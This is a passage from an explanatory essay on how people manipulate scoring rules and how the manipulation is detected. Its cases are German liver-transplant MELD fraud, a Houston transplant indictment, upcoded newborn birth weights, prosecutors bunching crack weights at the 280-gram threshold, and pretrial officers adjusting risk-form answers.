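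Otto (2013), a transplant surgeon in Mainz, gives an example in *Regelverstöße in der Transplantationsmedizin*, a presentation on rule violations. A patient has a creatinine of 1.2, a bilirubin of 8.5 and an INR of 1.8. In the MELD formula, these contribute 1.7, 8.1 and 6.6, which with a constant of 6.4 give a score of 23. If the hospital falsely reports two dialysis sessions, the creatinine term rises to 13.3 and the score to 34, although the blood tests have not changed, and the patient moves ahead of someone with an accurate score of 30.

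Those eleven points mattered a great deal because a patient at 23 would normally have had a long wait. In September 2010, German patients received livers through the standard procedure at an average score of 34, according to *Experience Since MELD Implementation*.

### Dialysis that never happened

In 2012, the German public learned that staff at the university hospital in Göttingen had reported false data to Eurotransplant. Investigators soon found irregularities elsewhere, and a commission set up by the German Medical Association, hospitals and health insurers examined all 24 German liver transplant centers. It looked for sudden jumps in MELD scores, implausible laboratory values and reports of dialysis, and checked whether patients had met the rules for joining the waiting list.

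The commission found systematic violations at four centers. Otto's presentation gives the final figures for transplants in 2010 and 2011:

| | Liver transplants | Patients checked | Patients with violations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Göttingen | 89 | 59 | 29 |
| Munich (Technical University) | 71 | 57 | 32 |
| Leipzig | 182 | 126 | 53 |
| Münster | 75 | 49 | 22 |
| Other 20 centers | 1,886 | 512 | 64 |

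At the four centers, 47 percent of the patients checked had at least one violation, compared with about 13 percent at the other centers. Fifteen centers had smaller violations that the commission did not consider systematic or deliberate, and five had none. The Belgian broadcaster BRF reported that the university hospital in Münster rejected the accusations. According to Verrel (2013), prosecutors were investigating at three of the four centers.

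Some violations involved no false entry. A hospital that listed a patient with alcohol-related liver disease before six months of abstinence broke the rules even if everything it reported was true. The table shows 53 patients with violations in Leipzig, while FragDenStaat, which publishes government documents, counts 37 patients there whose data had been manipulated to make them look sicker. The difference may also reflect different stages of the investigation, but it suggests that the violation rate overstates the rate of misreporting.

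False dialysis reports were the simplest method and fairly easy to check, because real dialysis leaves treatment records. Otto lists several ways to tamper with the laboratory values. Someone could add urine to a blood sample to raise the creatinine, put extra citrate in the tube to slow clotting, or send in another patient's blood. They could also pick values from a day when the patient was briefly much worse, or combine values from different days, so that every number could be correct but the set would be misleading.

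One method on the list is for a doctor to give the patient a blood thinner, which actually raises the INR. The laboratory measures the INR correctly and the hospital reports it correctly, but the number no longer shows how badly the liver is working. An auditor who compared the report with the laboratory's files would find no discrepancy, and would have to notice the drug to detect the manipulation.

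### The surgeon's acquittal and the new rules

Prosecutors charged the Göttingen surgeon with attempted manslaughter, arguing that patients pushed down the list might have died. A regional court acquitted the surgeon in May 2015. Germany's Federal Court of Justice upheld the acquittal in BGH's *Versuchter Totschlag und/oder versuchte Körperverletzung* (2017), which considered the eight cases prosecutors appealed.

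In six of the eight, the surgeon had arranged for false reports of dialysis. The courts accepted that the surgeon wanted to improve the patients' chances and knew that someone else might lose a liver as a result. But intent to kill requires more than knowing the risk. The regional court found that the surgeon had trusted that the first patient overtaken would get another suitable offer in time. Nobody could predict how the false entry would affect patients further down the list, because hospitals often turned down offers and nearly 35 percent of German livers between October 2008 and October 2011 went through a faster procedure in which hospitals chose the recipient themselves.

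The other two cases concerned only the early listing of patients with alcohol-related liver disease. The Federal Court held that breaking the six-month abstinence rule could not support a conviction, partly because the medical association had exceeded its legal authority in making it. The court thus treated defying a questionable rule differently from inventing a treatment. It did not approve of the false reports, and it noted that parliament had since made such conduct a crime.

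That law, passed in July 2013, allows up to two years in prison for anyone who deliberately misrecords or misreports a patient's health to favor the patient on the waiting list. Hospitals must now discuss transplant candidates in a conference of several specialties, and Verrel also lists published audit reports and a commitment to remove financial incentives for transplants. The courts found no evidence that the Göttingen surgeon had taken improper payments or acted mainly to boost a reputation. Otto, however, counts hospital finances, careers, prestige and bonuses among the general causes of misconduct.

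The commission must now inspect every center on site at least once every three years, even if it suspects nothing, according to the Bundesärztekammer's *Tätigkeitsbericht 2024/2025*. From December 2024 to November 2025, it completed reviews of 58 transplant programs, half on site and half in writing. An independent office also takes confidential or anonymous reports, and received 24 in that period. Auditors have been allowed to arrive unannounced since August 2012, according to the Sächsische Landesärztekammer, Saxony's medical association, but the commission normally tells a center the date beforehand. Most of the transplants under review were from 2019 to 2021, so a false entry could go undetected for years.

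### Donors who could not exist

In Houston, the alleged changes made it impossible for patients to get a transplant. The US waiting list records which donors each candidate can accept, for instance by age and weight, so that hospitals don't waste time on unsuitable organs. If these limits exclude every realistic donor, the patient stays on the list but never gets an offer.

Memorial Hermann, a Houston hospital system, stopped its liver and kidney transplants in 2024 after finding what it called "inappropriate changes" to the criteria for acceptable donors, according to Hoodline's *Feds say Houston transplant star faked charts kept patients from organ offers* (2026), which cites the Houston Chronicle. Law & Crime reports that one entry required the liver donor to be a toddler weighing 300 pounds, which can't have been a medical judgment about a suitable donor.

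In January 2026, a federal grand jury indicted John Stevenson Bynon Jr., who had directed the hospital's abdominal transplant program, on five counts of making false statements in health care matters. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Houston transplant doctor indicted for making false statements in patients' medical records* says that patients, their families and other members of the care team did not know about the entries. It does not suggest a motive. The Star Tribune reports that the alleged changes took place between March 2023 and March 2024.

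The indictment concerns five patients. One could not receive transplant offers for about 149 days and died in February 2024, according to The Independent's *Houston doctor indicted on charges he falsified records*. Another could not receive them for about 69 days and died during transplant surgery in December 2023. A third, who urgently needed a liver, died two days after the alleged entry. The other two went to different hospitals and received transplants. The indictment does not establish that an earlier offer would have saved the three who died.

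Bynon pleaded not guilty. In a May 2026 motion to dismiss the case, he acknowledged changing the criteria for five patients but said he did it to help them, according to ABC13's *Former surgeon accused of altering patient records* (2026). He argued that they were too ill for surgery and that he kept them active on the list until they improved, in line with guidance from the COVID-19 pandemic. However, a hospital can mark a candidate who is too ill for surgery as temporarily inactive, which would have let the rest of the team know what was happening. Prosecutors replied that a jury should weigh the defense's arguments at trial, according to Puresource News.

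The court had set Bynon's trial for June 22, but the case was still open in August, when Parker, Saavedra and Martinez (2026) reported in *Former Memorial Hermann transplant physician accused of falsifying patient records* that he was due back in federal court on August 20. He faces up to five years in prison on each count, as well as three civil cases. The national transplant network declared Memorial Hermann a member not in good standing in February 2025.

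If the allegations are true, the Houston entries harmed the patients they described and left more livers for everyone else, unlike the German false entries, which helped the patients listed and put others at risk. A search for suspiciously high scores, like the one in Germany, would have missed the Houston entries. An auditor could instead look for active patients who receive no offers, or for donor criteria that no real donor could meet.

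### Balloon pumps for heart patients

A hospital can also raise a patient's priority by changing the treatment and reporting it truthfully. In October 2018, the United States replaced its three main tiers of urgency for adult heart transplants with six. A patient's tier depends largely on the support they need to stay alive. A patient with an intra-aortic balloon pump, a device threaded into the main artery to help the heart, can qualify for the second tier if measurements also show dangerously weak circulation. A patient treated only with drugs that strengthen the heartbeat usually qualifies for the third or fourth.

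*Practice Changes at U.S. Transplant Centers After the New Adult Heart Allocation Policy* (William Parker and colleagues, 2020) compared about 1,600 patients who joined the transplant list in the winter and spring before the policy changed with a similar number who joined a year later. The share listed with a balloon pump rose by 4 percentage points, and the share on ECMO, a machine that takes over for the heart and lungs, rose by about 1 point. The share listed on low-dose drugs fell by 18 points. The share of patients in the second tier was 14 points higher than it would have been if hospitals had treated patients as before.

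A balloon pump is easy to verify, and nothing suggests that hospitals reported pumps they hadn't used. The treatment itself changed, though not necessarily for the patients' benefit. The pump can cause bleeding or cut off blood to a leg, and it often keeps the patient in a hospital bed. If a patient would have done equally well on drugs, the pump mainly served to get them a heart sooner.

Some doctors may have been offering better treatment to patients in real danger, and the study cannot distinguish these doctors from those responding to the ranking. A pump is also a weaker sign of urgency once doctors use it in less sick patients. A patient whose doctor sticks to drugs because they are working may then wait longer than an equally sick patient with a pump.

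Some of the movement also came from exceptions. The share of listings that relied on one rose by 12 percentage points, more than the increases for balloon pumps and ECMO combined. To get an exception, a hospital argues in writing that a patient is as urgent as those in a higher tier despite not meeting its criteria, and a review board can refuse. Exceptions therefore override the criteria openly, and their rise shows either that the new criteria missed many urgent patients or that hospitals had become more willing to request them.

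### One patient or the whole list

Many doctors who bend the rules believe they are doing their job. Wynia and colleagues, quoted by AAFP, suggest that such doctors may see it as a covert form of advocacy "and even a professional obligation." A doctor has promised to look after the patient, not the insurer's budget, and may know facts about the patient that the rule doesn't cover. Caseworkers who slant an assessment to help a foster family can make a similar argument.

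Transplant doctors also argue that the ranking itself is wrong. The Federal Court acknowledged that MELD scores can underrate some patients, such as those with little muscle, whose creatinine stays low. Eurotransplant must follow the order even if everyone knows that someone lower down needs the liver more. Critics also object to giving livers to the sickest patients, who often die anyway. Otto presents Eurotransplant figures for 2007 and 2008 in which 79 percent of recipients with scores below 20 survived the first year, but only 57 percent of those with scores of 35 or more did. Otto classes this complaint as an "excuse" for misconduct.

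This is a reasonable argument for changing the score, but it doesn't fit the Göttingen cases well, because the surgeon was not giving livers to those with the most to gain. The patients were already in life-threatening condition, and one had cancer that had spread beyond the liver, which normally excludes a patient because the cancer is likely to return.

The main objection to helping one patient this way is that it harms someone the doctor can't see. The next person on the transplant list also has a doctor, who may have reported an honest score. If that doctor starts adding false dialysis sessions too, the two patients return to their original order, the scores become useless, and the patient with the most scrupulous doctor comes last. Deceiving an insurer rarely takes treatment from an identifiable person, which may be why many physicians in the surveys accepted it. But other people still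 pay for it through premiums or taxes, and the false chart may mislead the patient's next doctor.

False entries can also hurt people who are not yet on any list, by discouraging donation. Germany had 1,200 deceased organ donors in 2011 and 876 in 2013, and Saxony's medical association blamed the scandal for the decline. Donations had already begun to fall before the news broke, so the scandal probably doesn't explain the whole decline. But the false entries only changed who got a liver and did not add any livers, so losing even a few dozen donors would outweigh the benefit to the patients who were moved up.

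Doctors who think the rules are unfair to their patient usually have an honest alternative, such as appealing to the insurer or asking for an exception on the transplant list. The request shows what the doctor wants and why, and someone who can see the other cases decides. How well this works depends on the reviewer. In Werner's survey, doctors were more willing to misrepresent the facts when appeals were slower and less likely to succeed. In Wynia's survey, fear of prosecution made no clear difference. Faster and fairer appeals may therefore prevent more false entries than heavier penalties would, at least in insurance.

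## Weights recorded at a threshold: newborns in Germany and crack cocaine in US courts

German auditors could check a reported dialysis session against the hospital's treatment files. A newborn's weight is harder to check because it changes within days, and nobody can weigh drugs that a witness only remembers buying. But when a rule changes abruptly at one value, the pattern of recorded values can show that people responded to the rule, even if no single entry looks wrong.

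### Counting cases on both sides of a line

Most quantities vary smoothly across a large group. If a hospital has 110 operations that last 90 to 99 minutes, it will probably have slightly more or slightly fewer that last 80 to 89. Suppose an insurer starts paying extra for operations of 90 minutes or longer, and the recorded times change as follows:

| Recorded length | Operations in the year before | Operations in the year after |
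|---|---|---|
| 60–69 minutes | 140 | 140 |
| 70–79 minutes | 130 | 120 |
| 80–89 minutes | 120 | 70 |
| 90–99 minutes | 110 | 170 |
| 100–109 minutes | 100 | 100 |
| 110–119 minutes | 90 | 90 |

There are 60 extra operations just above the threshold and 60 missing below it. Economists call this pile-up bunching, and the size of the excess measures the response to the threshold. Of the 250 operations that would have been recorded at 70 to 89 minutes, 60, or 24 percent, were recorded above the threshold instead. The location of the gap shows that staff recorded longer times. If the missing operations had been in the bands above 100 minutes, staff would have been recording shorter ones.

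The counts don't show what changed. Surgeons may actually have worked more slowly. Or staff may have begun to include preparation time they used to leave out, or written 91 when the true figure was 86.

Rounding complicates the test. Ninety minutes is an hour and a half, so people write 90 for operations that took 88 or 93, a pattern called heaping. If heaping put 140 operations in the 90-minute band before the insurer paid extra, an analyst who saw only the later data would mistake 30 rounded times for a response to money. Comparing the threshold with other round numbers, such as 60 and 120, helps if people round equally often there. The test is stronger if the insurer moves the threshold to a number like 97 minutes, which hardly anyone rounds to, because a new pile there almost certainly comes from the rule.

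### Newborns just under the line

Until 2003, German hospitals received a daily rate for newborn care. The fixed payments per case that replaced it depend partly on birth weight and jump at eight thresholds between 600 and 2,500 grams. In 2010, a hospital received an average of €27,205 for a surviving baby of 1,250 to 1,499 grams, but €13,848 for one of 1,500 to 1,999 grams. Recording 1,490 grams instead of 1,510 therefore brought in over €13,000 more for a baby who needed almost the same care. Newborns lose about a tenth of their weight in the first few days, so weighing the baby again later can't show what it weighed at birth.

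Jürges and Köberlein (2015), in *What explains DRG upcoding in neonatology*, used official records of about 10 million births from 1996 to 2010, which give weights to the gram. For each threshold, they calculated the share of babies within 25 grams who were recorded below it. Without manipulation or rounding, the share should be about half. After the reform, it reached 80 to 90 percent at 1,000, 1,250 and 1,500 grams. In 2008, hospitals recorded 742 babies at 1,480 to 1,499 grams and only 65 at 1,500 to 1,519.

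If half of those 807 babies really weighed more than 1,500 grams, about 340 of that half, or five in six, were recorded below the threshold. That share is probably too high, because some of the babies recorded just below 1,500 grams seem to have weighed more than 1,519 grams.

Rounding can't explain the shift. The share of weights recorded as exact multiples of 100 grams did fall from 17 percent in 1996 to 13 percent in 2010, perhaps because of digital scales, so a baby once recorded at 1,500 grams might now be recorded at 1,493. But less rounding should have moved babies below every round number. At 700, 1,100, 1,300 and 1,700 grams, where the payment doesn't change, the share below the line stayed at about 40 percent throughout. It is under half because a weight rounded to exactly 1,100, for example, counts as above the line. The weights of stillborn babies, who bring in no payment for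 neonatal care, showed no jump at the reform either.

Factors other than money also influenced recorded weights. Even under the daily rate, hospitals had recorded some babies as under 1,000 or 1,500 grams when they weighed more. Jürges and Köberlein suggest that this improved hospitals' quality statistics, because an extra baby in the "very low birth weight" group raises the number treated and, if it is relatively heavy, the survival rate. Bunching was also greater at thresholds that were easy to remember. At 875 grams, which is harder to remember, the share of babies recorded below the threshold hardly changed after the reform, although a weight below it was worth thousands of euros.

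The economists drew a smooth curve through the distribution of recorded weights and counted the babies in excess of the curve in a 30-gram band below each threshold. They estimated about 12,100 such babies between 2003 and 2010, and €114 million in extra payments. The yearly amount rose from €5.6 million to €22.3 million. The 1,500-gram threshold accounted for 40 percent of the money. A band of 20 or 40 grams barely changes the number of babies, but a 10-gram band gives about 7,000 and a 50-gram band gives about 15,100, though rounding probably inflates the 50-gram figure.

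The €114 million may overstate what hospitals gained as a group. Germany recalculates the payments every year from the costs of a sample of hospitals. A baby of 1,510 grams costs more to treat than most in its proper group and less than most in the next lighter group, so recording it in the lighter group lowers the average cost of both. Payments for both groups should then fall a little, including at hospitals that record every weight correctly.

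### Were the babies sicker?

A sympathetic explanation is that staff recorded lower weights for babies who needed more care than their weight suggested. Illness alone could not produce too many recorded weights just below each payment threshold and too few just above it, but it might explain which babies' weights staff lowered. Jürges and Köberlein tested this with hospital quality data for 2006 to 2011. They used the overall relationship between weight and health to predict how healthy babies in each 25-gram band should be, then checked whether babies on either side of each threshold differed from the prediction.

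One measure was gestational age, the length of the pregnancy. Babies recorded just above the thresholds generally had a higher gestational age than expected. At 750, 1,500, 2,000 and 2,500 grams, the difference across the threshold was about two to four days. Staff had evidently lowered the recorded weights of the more premature babies and left those of the more mature ones unchanged. This fits the sympathetic explanation, because premature babies stay in the hospital longer.

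The sickest babies, however, were the least likely to be below the line. The Apgar score rates a baby's breathing, pulse and other signs minutes after birth. Of the small babies with a critically low score at five minutes, 56 percent died within a week, compared with 0.3 percent of the others. At most thresholds up to 1,500 grams, babies with critically low scores and babies who died in their first week appeared above the line more often than expected. One possible reason is that if a baby dies within four days, the hospital receives a flat €3,037 whatever the recorded weight, so it gains nothing by changing the weight.

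The difference in deaths may also arise because small hospitals, which transfer such babies elsewhere and have no reason to alter the weight, lose more of them. When the economists looked only at births with a specialist in newborn care present, the difference shrank but did not disappear.

Staff therefore seem to have responded to the higher payments, but not purely to maximize profit. A hospital bears the cost of treating a baby whatever weight it records, so if it cared only about profit, it would shift every baby likely to survive into the higher-paying weight category. Jürges and Köberlein think doctors and midwives found it easier to cheat when the higher payment matched the care the baby would need. That is plausible, but the data contain no statements from the staff who weighed the babies.

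Misreporting best explains the pile. More complete recording doesn't explain it, because the hospitals were already recording each baby's weight, and doctors could not have timed thousands of births to within 20 grams. Some staff may have weighed a baby twice and recorded the lower figure, which would mean they selected the weight rather than invented it. The treatment does not seem to have changed. Reif, Wichert and Wuppermann studied all German hospital births from 2005 to 2011 and found no difference in the quantity or quality of care for babies recorded below the payment thresholds.

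The same payment system also has a threshold that could change the care itself. For some newborns, the payment rises by about €20,000 if artificial ventilation lasts 121 hours instead of 120. The record of an extra hour would be accurate, but the extra ventilation would add to the risk of infection. Jürges and Köberlein did not have the data to look for bunching at this threshold. They also warn against replacing birth weight with gestational age in the payment formula because, although gestational age is harder to falsify, doctors might then have a reason not to stop a premature labor.

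### From 50 grams to 280

In US federal courts, the weight of the drugs can decide the minimum prison sentence. Until 2010, trafficking 50 grams of crack cocaine carried at least ten years, while the same minimum for powder cocaine required 5,000 grams. Most crack defendants were Black, and the 100-to-1 ratio drew decades of criticism. The Fair Sentencing Act of August 2010 raised the ten-year threshold for crack to 280 grams. The scoring rule here is a statute that converts a recorded weight into a minimum sentence, not a model trained on past cases to make predictions. Anyone who influences the recorded weight can therefore influence the sentence.

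In *Racial Disparities in Federal Sentencing*, published in the Review of Economic Studies, Tuttle (2025) used the change in the crack threshold to 280 grams to look for bunching in recorded weights. Crack is the only drug whose federal threshold has moved since the 1980s. Most other thresholds are round numbers, such as 500 or 1,000 grams, where weights cluster anyway. Hardly any cases were recorded at 280 grams before it became the threshold.

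The recorded weight can be far from what the police found. A probation officer prepares a sentencing report, partly in consultation with the prosecutor, and the judge decides the amount. Under the sentencing guidelines, the court approximates the amount if the seizure doesn't reflect the scale of the offense. If a witness says they bought 12 grams a week for 24 weeks, that adds 288 grams that nobody weighed. In a conspiracy case, the court can hold each member responsible for drugs that others in the group sold.

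Tuttle's *Online Appendix for “Racial Disparities in Federal Sentencing”* (2022) describes the case of David Murrell, who had 168 grams of crack when he was arrested. The government first added 250 grams based on an informant's word, but the judge rejected that addition. A revised report then converted $6,000.50 in cash into crack at about $47 a gram, which added 127.58 grams and brought the total to 295.58, just over the threshold. At $54 a gram, the total would have been just under it. The calculation also assumed that all the cash came from selling crack.

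Cooper (2022), in *The Power of Minimum Sentencing*, found that across five drugs, 83 percent of cases exactly at the ten-year threshold included a conspiracy charge, compared with about 45 percent of cases somewhat below it. This suggests that prosecutors use conspiracy charges to reach the threshold. But weights in conspiracy cases are often estimates, and people estimate in round numbers, so some of those cases would probably have been at 500 or 1,000 grams anyway.

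### Where the extra cases came from

Tuttle analyzed 50,273 crack cases of up to 1,000 grams. The table compares the recorded weights in cases sentenced under the 1999–2010 guidelines with those in cases under the 2011–2015 guidelines.

| Recorded weight | Share of cases, 1999–2010 | Change afterward, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| Under 5 grams | 11.3% | +2.0 |
| 5–28 grams | 29.7% | −7.5 |
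| 28–50 grams | 11.0% | +3.5 |
| 50–60 grams | 7.1% | −0.5 |
| 60–100 grams | 12.4% | −0.8 |
| 100–280 grams | 19.0% | −1.3 |
| 280–290 grams | 0.5% | +3.3 |
| 290–1,000 grams | 9.0% | +1.4 |

The share at 280 to 290 grams rose almost eightfold, to 3.8 percent. (The increase at 28 to 50 grams is also what one would expect, because the law moved the five-year line from 5 grams to 28.)

Changes in dealers' behavior probably don't explain the cluster of cases at 280 to 290 grams. A dealer who knew the law would want to stay below 280 grams, so the cases should have clustered below that weight instead. In data from the Drug Enforcement Administration, the share of seizures and undercover purchases at 280 to 290 grams fell from 0.10 to 0.04 percent. This also makes it unlikely that agents kept buying from a suspect until they reached the new threshold. If local authorities had begun sending large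 cases to federal court, the share of such cases in Florida's state courts might have fallen, but it did not.

The cluster of cases at 280 grams doesn't seem to reflect leniency, because cases above 290 grams became slightly more common. They should have become rarer if prosecutors had agreed to record 280 grams for people who had sold, say, 400, in return for guilty pleas. The share of cases between 50 and 280 grams fell by 2.7 percentage points, enough to account for 80 percent of the increase at the threshold, with a margin of error from 48 to 114 percent. Other parts of the distribution also changed, and the test doesn't follow individual cases.

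Plea bargaining can't be the whole explanation for the bunching, because it also appears in cases that went to trial, where the weight was not settled in a plea deal. In those cases, the share at 280 to 290 grams rose by 6.7 percentage points, twice the overall increase. Defendants may be more likely to insist on a trial when they think the weight is inflated, so the larger increase doesn't show that trials cause bunching.

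Cooper found similar evidence after the First Step Act of 2018 made mandatory minimums less severe. Where bunching of Black and Hispanic defendants at the threshold declined, more of their cases appeared just below it, which suggests that prosecutors had been moving such cases up to the threshold.

### The prosecutors' files

The cluster of cases at the threshold first appears in the case management system of the US Attorneys' offices, which prosecute federal crimes. The share of crack cases recorded there at 280 to 290 grams rose from 0.4 to 8.2 percent. These percentages exclude cases with no recorded weight, which made up more than two thirds of crack cases after 2010. If none of the excluded cases belonged in that range, the increase was only 2.4 percentage points, close to the result in the sentencing data.

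The files identify the lead attorney, so Tuttle could check whether all prosecutors were doing this. About seven in ten showed no sign of it. Among attorneys with at least ten drug cases after 2010, 29.7 percent had more than 0.4 percent of their cases at 280 to 290 grams, the normal share before then. This test is lenient, because a single case is usually enough to exceed that share. Two statistical methods that allow for chance and for differences between cases gave figures of 22 to 30 percent.

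The habit also seems specific to certain attorneys. Those with many cases just above the old 50-gram threshold tended to have more at 280 grams later, and those who moved to another district usually continued the pattern there. After one arrived, colleagues in the new district also began to have more cases at the threshold. Judges with many cases at 280 grams, by contrast, did not have unusually many at the other crack thresholds. Offices don't assign cases at random, so some attorneys may receive more cases of a certain kind, but that would not easily explain why the same attorneys had many cases at the old threshold and then at the new one.

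After 2010, defendants recorded with 270 to 280 grams of crack received an average sentence of 9.6 years, while those recorded with 280 to 290 grams received 11.4. Bjerk (2017), however, in *Mandatory Minimums and the Sentencing of Federal Drug Crimes*, found that eligibility for a mandatory minimum did not affect crack sentences on average. Tuttle finds the same for 2011 and 2012, the years Bjerk studied, but finds that the gap opened later, as the guidelines became milder for people below 280 grams. The 2010 law still shortened crack sentences by about 1.3 years on average, although bunching reduced that benefit.

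### A higher standard of proof

Until 2013, a judge could decide whether the drugs weighed enough to trigger a mandatory minimum sentence, and needed only to find it more likely than not. On June 17 of that year, the Supreme Court ruled in *Alleyne v. United States* that a jury must find, beyond a reasonable doubt, any fact that raises a mandatory minimum. Most defendants plead guilty and never face a jury, but the ruling let their lawyers credibly threaten to contest a weight backed by weak evidence.

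In the prosecutors' files, the share of cases at 280 to 290 grams was 9.1 percent in 2011–2013 and 6.8 percent in 2014–2016. Because the share was already changing from year to year, Tuttle also compared the change around the ruling on June 17, 2013, with that around the same date in other years. Within 130 days of the ruling, the share fell by 15 percentage points more than in the other years. The drop could exceed the 9.1 percent average only because bunching had surged shortly before the ruling. The estimate is imprecise, and with a 60-day window it is not statistically distinguishable from zero.

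That same summer, in August 2013, Attorney General Eric Holder sent prosecutors a memo telling them not to charge amounts that trigger a mandatory minimum against nonviolent defendants with short criminal records. More than 67 percent of the defendants at 280 to 290 grams had records too long to qualify, and bunching did not change when a later attorney general, Jeff Sessions, withdrew the policy in 2017. A study summarized in the American Judges Association's *(How Much) Do Mandatory Minimums Matter* (2020) attributes the memo's limited effect partly to exceptions that had already brought many eligible defendants below the minimum. That study is about sentences, so it doesn't rule out an effect on recorded weights. The court ruling is the better explanation for the drop, but the memo may have contributed.

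The prosecutors' strongest defense is that they were using lawful discretion. The law lets them count drugs nobody seized, and before 2010 a prosecutor who could prove 150 grams had little reason to look for another 130. Some of the new entries may therefore be true amounts that nobody had previously bothered to establish. But if the evidence had been solid in every case, the ruling's higher standard of proof should have made little difference. The fall in bunching after the ruling suggests that some of the amounts rested on evidence a jury might have rejected. It doesn't prove those amounts false, since a true claim can fall short of proof beyond a reasonable doubt, and about three quarters of the bunching remained after the ruling.

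### The difference by race

After 2010, the share of cases at 280 to 290 grams rose by 3.4 percentage points among Black and Hispanic defendants and by 1.3 points among white defendants. The sample contains only 544 white defendants from that period, so the second figure is based on about nine people. To test whether chance could explain the gap, Tuttle randomly assigned white defendants to the range 500 times, using the rate for Black and Hispanic defendants. Only 6 of those trials produced a gap as large as the real one.

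Larger drug operations don't appear to explain the gap either. Before 2010, recorded weights between 60 and 280 grams followed nearly the same distribution for both groups. The gap also remained among defendants with similar criminal histories, although it was not statistically clear among those with the longest histories. Prosecutors could have added all the extra grams through lawful discretion, but that would not explain why they used it less often against white defendants.

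Tuttle considers racial bias the most likely reason. In states where people searched Google for a racial slur more often, the increase for Black and Hispanic defendants was 3.9 points, compared with 2.0 points elsewhere. But that difference is only marginally significant, and the searches measure the attitudes of a state's residents, who may not resemble its federal prosecutors. The prosecutors' files don't record defendants' race, so nobody has been able to compare directly how an individual attorney treated Black, Hispanic and white defendants.

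## Pretrial and probation officers who fill in risk scores

Officers who fill in risk forms leave researchers less to count than prosecutors who push drug amounts over a threshold, because the prosecutors leave exact weights on file. Many answers on a risk form are a plain yes or no, and the officer may decide some of them alone after a conversation in a jail.

### Eight answers and a table

The eight answers on Virginia's pretrial form are worth these points, according to the Virginia Department of Criminal Justice Services' *Virginia Pretrial Risk Assessment Instrument (VPRAI) Instruction Manual* (2021).

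| Question | Points |
|---|---|
| On probation, parole or other active supervision when arrested | 2 |
| Charged with a felony drug, theft or fraud offense | 3 |
| Another charge pending | 2 |
| Any adult conviction for an offense that can bring jail time | 2 |
| Two or more missed court dates | 1 |
| Two or more violent convictions | 1 |
| Unemployed at the time of arrest | 1 |
| History of drug abuse | 2 |

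The Praxis is a table that turns the risk level and the charge into a recommendation. The recommendation changes from release to detention at 5 points for a violent felony or firearm charge, 9 for a violent misdemeanor, and 11 for nonviolent offenses and drunk driving.

The two answers that require judgment, employment and drug abuse, are worth 3 points together. They can determine the recommendation for anyone charged with a violent felony whose other six answers add up to 2, 3 or 4.

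Suppose police arrest a woman for illegally carrying a concealed weapon, which counts as a firearm offense. She has an old conviction (2 points) and another pending charge (2 points). Her 4 points put her in level 2, which carries a recommendation of release with weekly meetings. In the interview, she mentions she went through drug treatment nine years ago and has not used drugs since.

The manual lists past treatment as a sign of drug abuse, and one sign can be enough. But it also defines drug abuse as persistent and chronic use, and it sets no time limit, so neither yes nor no is a plainly false answer. A yes brings the defendant to 6 points and moves her to level 3, where the recommendation changes from release to detention. On a nonviolent felony charge, the answer would matter much less, because a yes would only add a monthly meeting to her court reminders.

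### What officers told Riley

Riley first held 26 interviews with pretrial supervisors and data analysts in 11 states, then another 48 in Virginia, where staff from 22 of the 35 pretrial agencies took part. The Virginia interviewees included 16 public defenders. Riley also visited eight jurisdictions, shadowing officers, attending bail hearings and going into two jails.

One officer described returning to the employment and drug questions when a defendant's score was close to a cutoff, to "play with it and change it to see where it falls." The recommendation usually stayed the same. In the few cases where it changed, the officer sometimes gave the defendant the better result if it seemed legitimate.

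This is less blatant than inventing a dialysis session, since either answer may be honest for someone with irregular work. But the officer saw the result before settling on an answer. The final score then partly reflects what the officer already thought should happen to the defendant, although the judge receives it as separate evidence.

Other differences involved no manipulation. One officer counted anyone who worked 20 hours a week as employed, whether or not they paid taxes on the income. A colleague in the same agency told Riley that the minimum was 30 hours and that odd jobs did not count. The manual sets the minimum at 20, so the second officer would wrongly record a man who regularly works 25 hours as unemployed, while apparently believing he was following the rules.

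Officers also used different evidence to judge drug abuse. One looked for counseling, convictions or failed drug tests. Another, in a different jurisdiction, relied entirely on talking to defendants. That officer said "a while" might mean two or three years to an officer and three days to someone with an addiction.

Officers suspected jail staff of inventing some refusals. Others were probably real but poorly informed, because jail staff sometimes asked defendants whether they wanted to talk to the agency without explaining why they might want to. A pretrial manager raised the problem with the sheriff and concluded that little would change, partly because the jail was too far from the sheriff's office for supervisors to monitor staff.

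A falsely recorded refusal can hurt the defendant. A public defender told Riley that courts hold it against clients when an officer notes that they were uncooperative, though not wanting to talk to an officer has nothing to do with turning up for court. Riley did not observe the conversations in which defendants supposedly refused, so the officers' suspicion is unconfirmed. The Virginia Department of Criminal Justice Services reports that the three agencies piloting its interview-free assessment now score nearly everyone eligible. Without an interview, officers have no opportunity to record a false refusal, but the pilot doesn't show how many there were before.

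### Getting around the 15 percent limit

Virginia's officers may openly enter a recommendation that differs from the Praxis tool's, but in no more than 15 percent of an agency's cases. One officer did this so often that the state asked about it, though he was never punished. Another thought nobody should override the tool.

Officers can also keep the recommendation and use a box for mitigating and aggravating facts to write to the judge. The manual encourages this, with the example of a defendant who has no history of drug abuse but a long history of alcohol abuse. Riley found that these explanations let officers argue against a recommendation without using up their agency's 15 percent. In a jurisdiction outside Virginia, pretrial supervisors added their own narratives to the judges' papers, which a participant described as "not based in science or best practices."

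Riley compares open and quiet overrides on four properties. Formality is how much rules or conventions govern the practice. Traceability is whether it leaves a record, and whether that record identifies the officer. Observability is about who can see it happen, such as a judge or the public. Enforceability is whether it breaks an explicit rule. The properties apply to the Virginia examples roughly as follows.

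| Practice | Formality | Traceability | Observability | Enforceability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Entering a different recommendation | High | Written reason and officer's name | Court and state agency | Breaks a rule only if the agency exceeds its limit |
| Arguing in the box for other facts | Fairly high | The text stays on file | Court | Breaks no clear rule |
| Changing a judged answer | None | The final answer stays, but not the reason for it | Usually only the officer | Breaks a rule if the answer contradicts the manual |
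| Reporting a refusal that never happened | None | The refusal is on file, but not the conversation | Jail staff and the defendant | Breaks a rule, but is hard to prove |

The 15 percent limit applies only to the first practice, and it may encourage the others. Suppose an agency's officers disagree with the Praxis in 20 of 100 cases. If they openly override all 20, the agency breaks the limit. If they override 15 and change answers in the other 5 to get the result they want, the agency appears to comply. A high compliance rate can therefore mean that officers accept the tool or that they have learned to change the answers they enter. Riley's interviews don't show how many agencies, if any, stay within the limit this way.

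### Overrides of 27,480 federal risk levels

Federal probation officers score people after conviction on 15 items worth up to 18 points in total, which place each person in one of four risk levels. An officer who thinks the level is wrong can choose another, with a supervisor's approval. These overrides are easier to study because the data include both the original level and the officer's. Cohen, Lowenkamp and colleagues (2020), in *Risk Assessment Overrides*, examined 259,571 people whom officers first assessed between August 2012 and July 2017.

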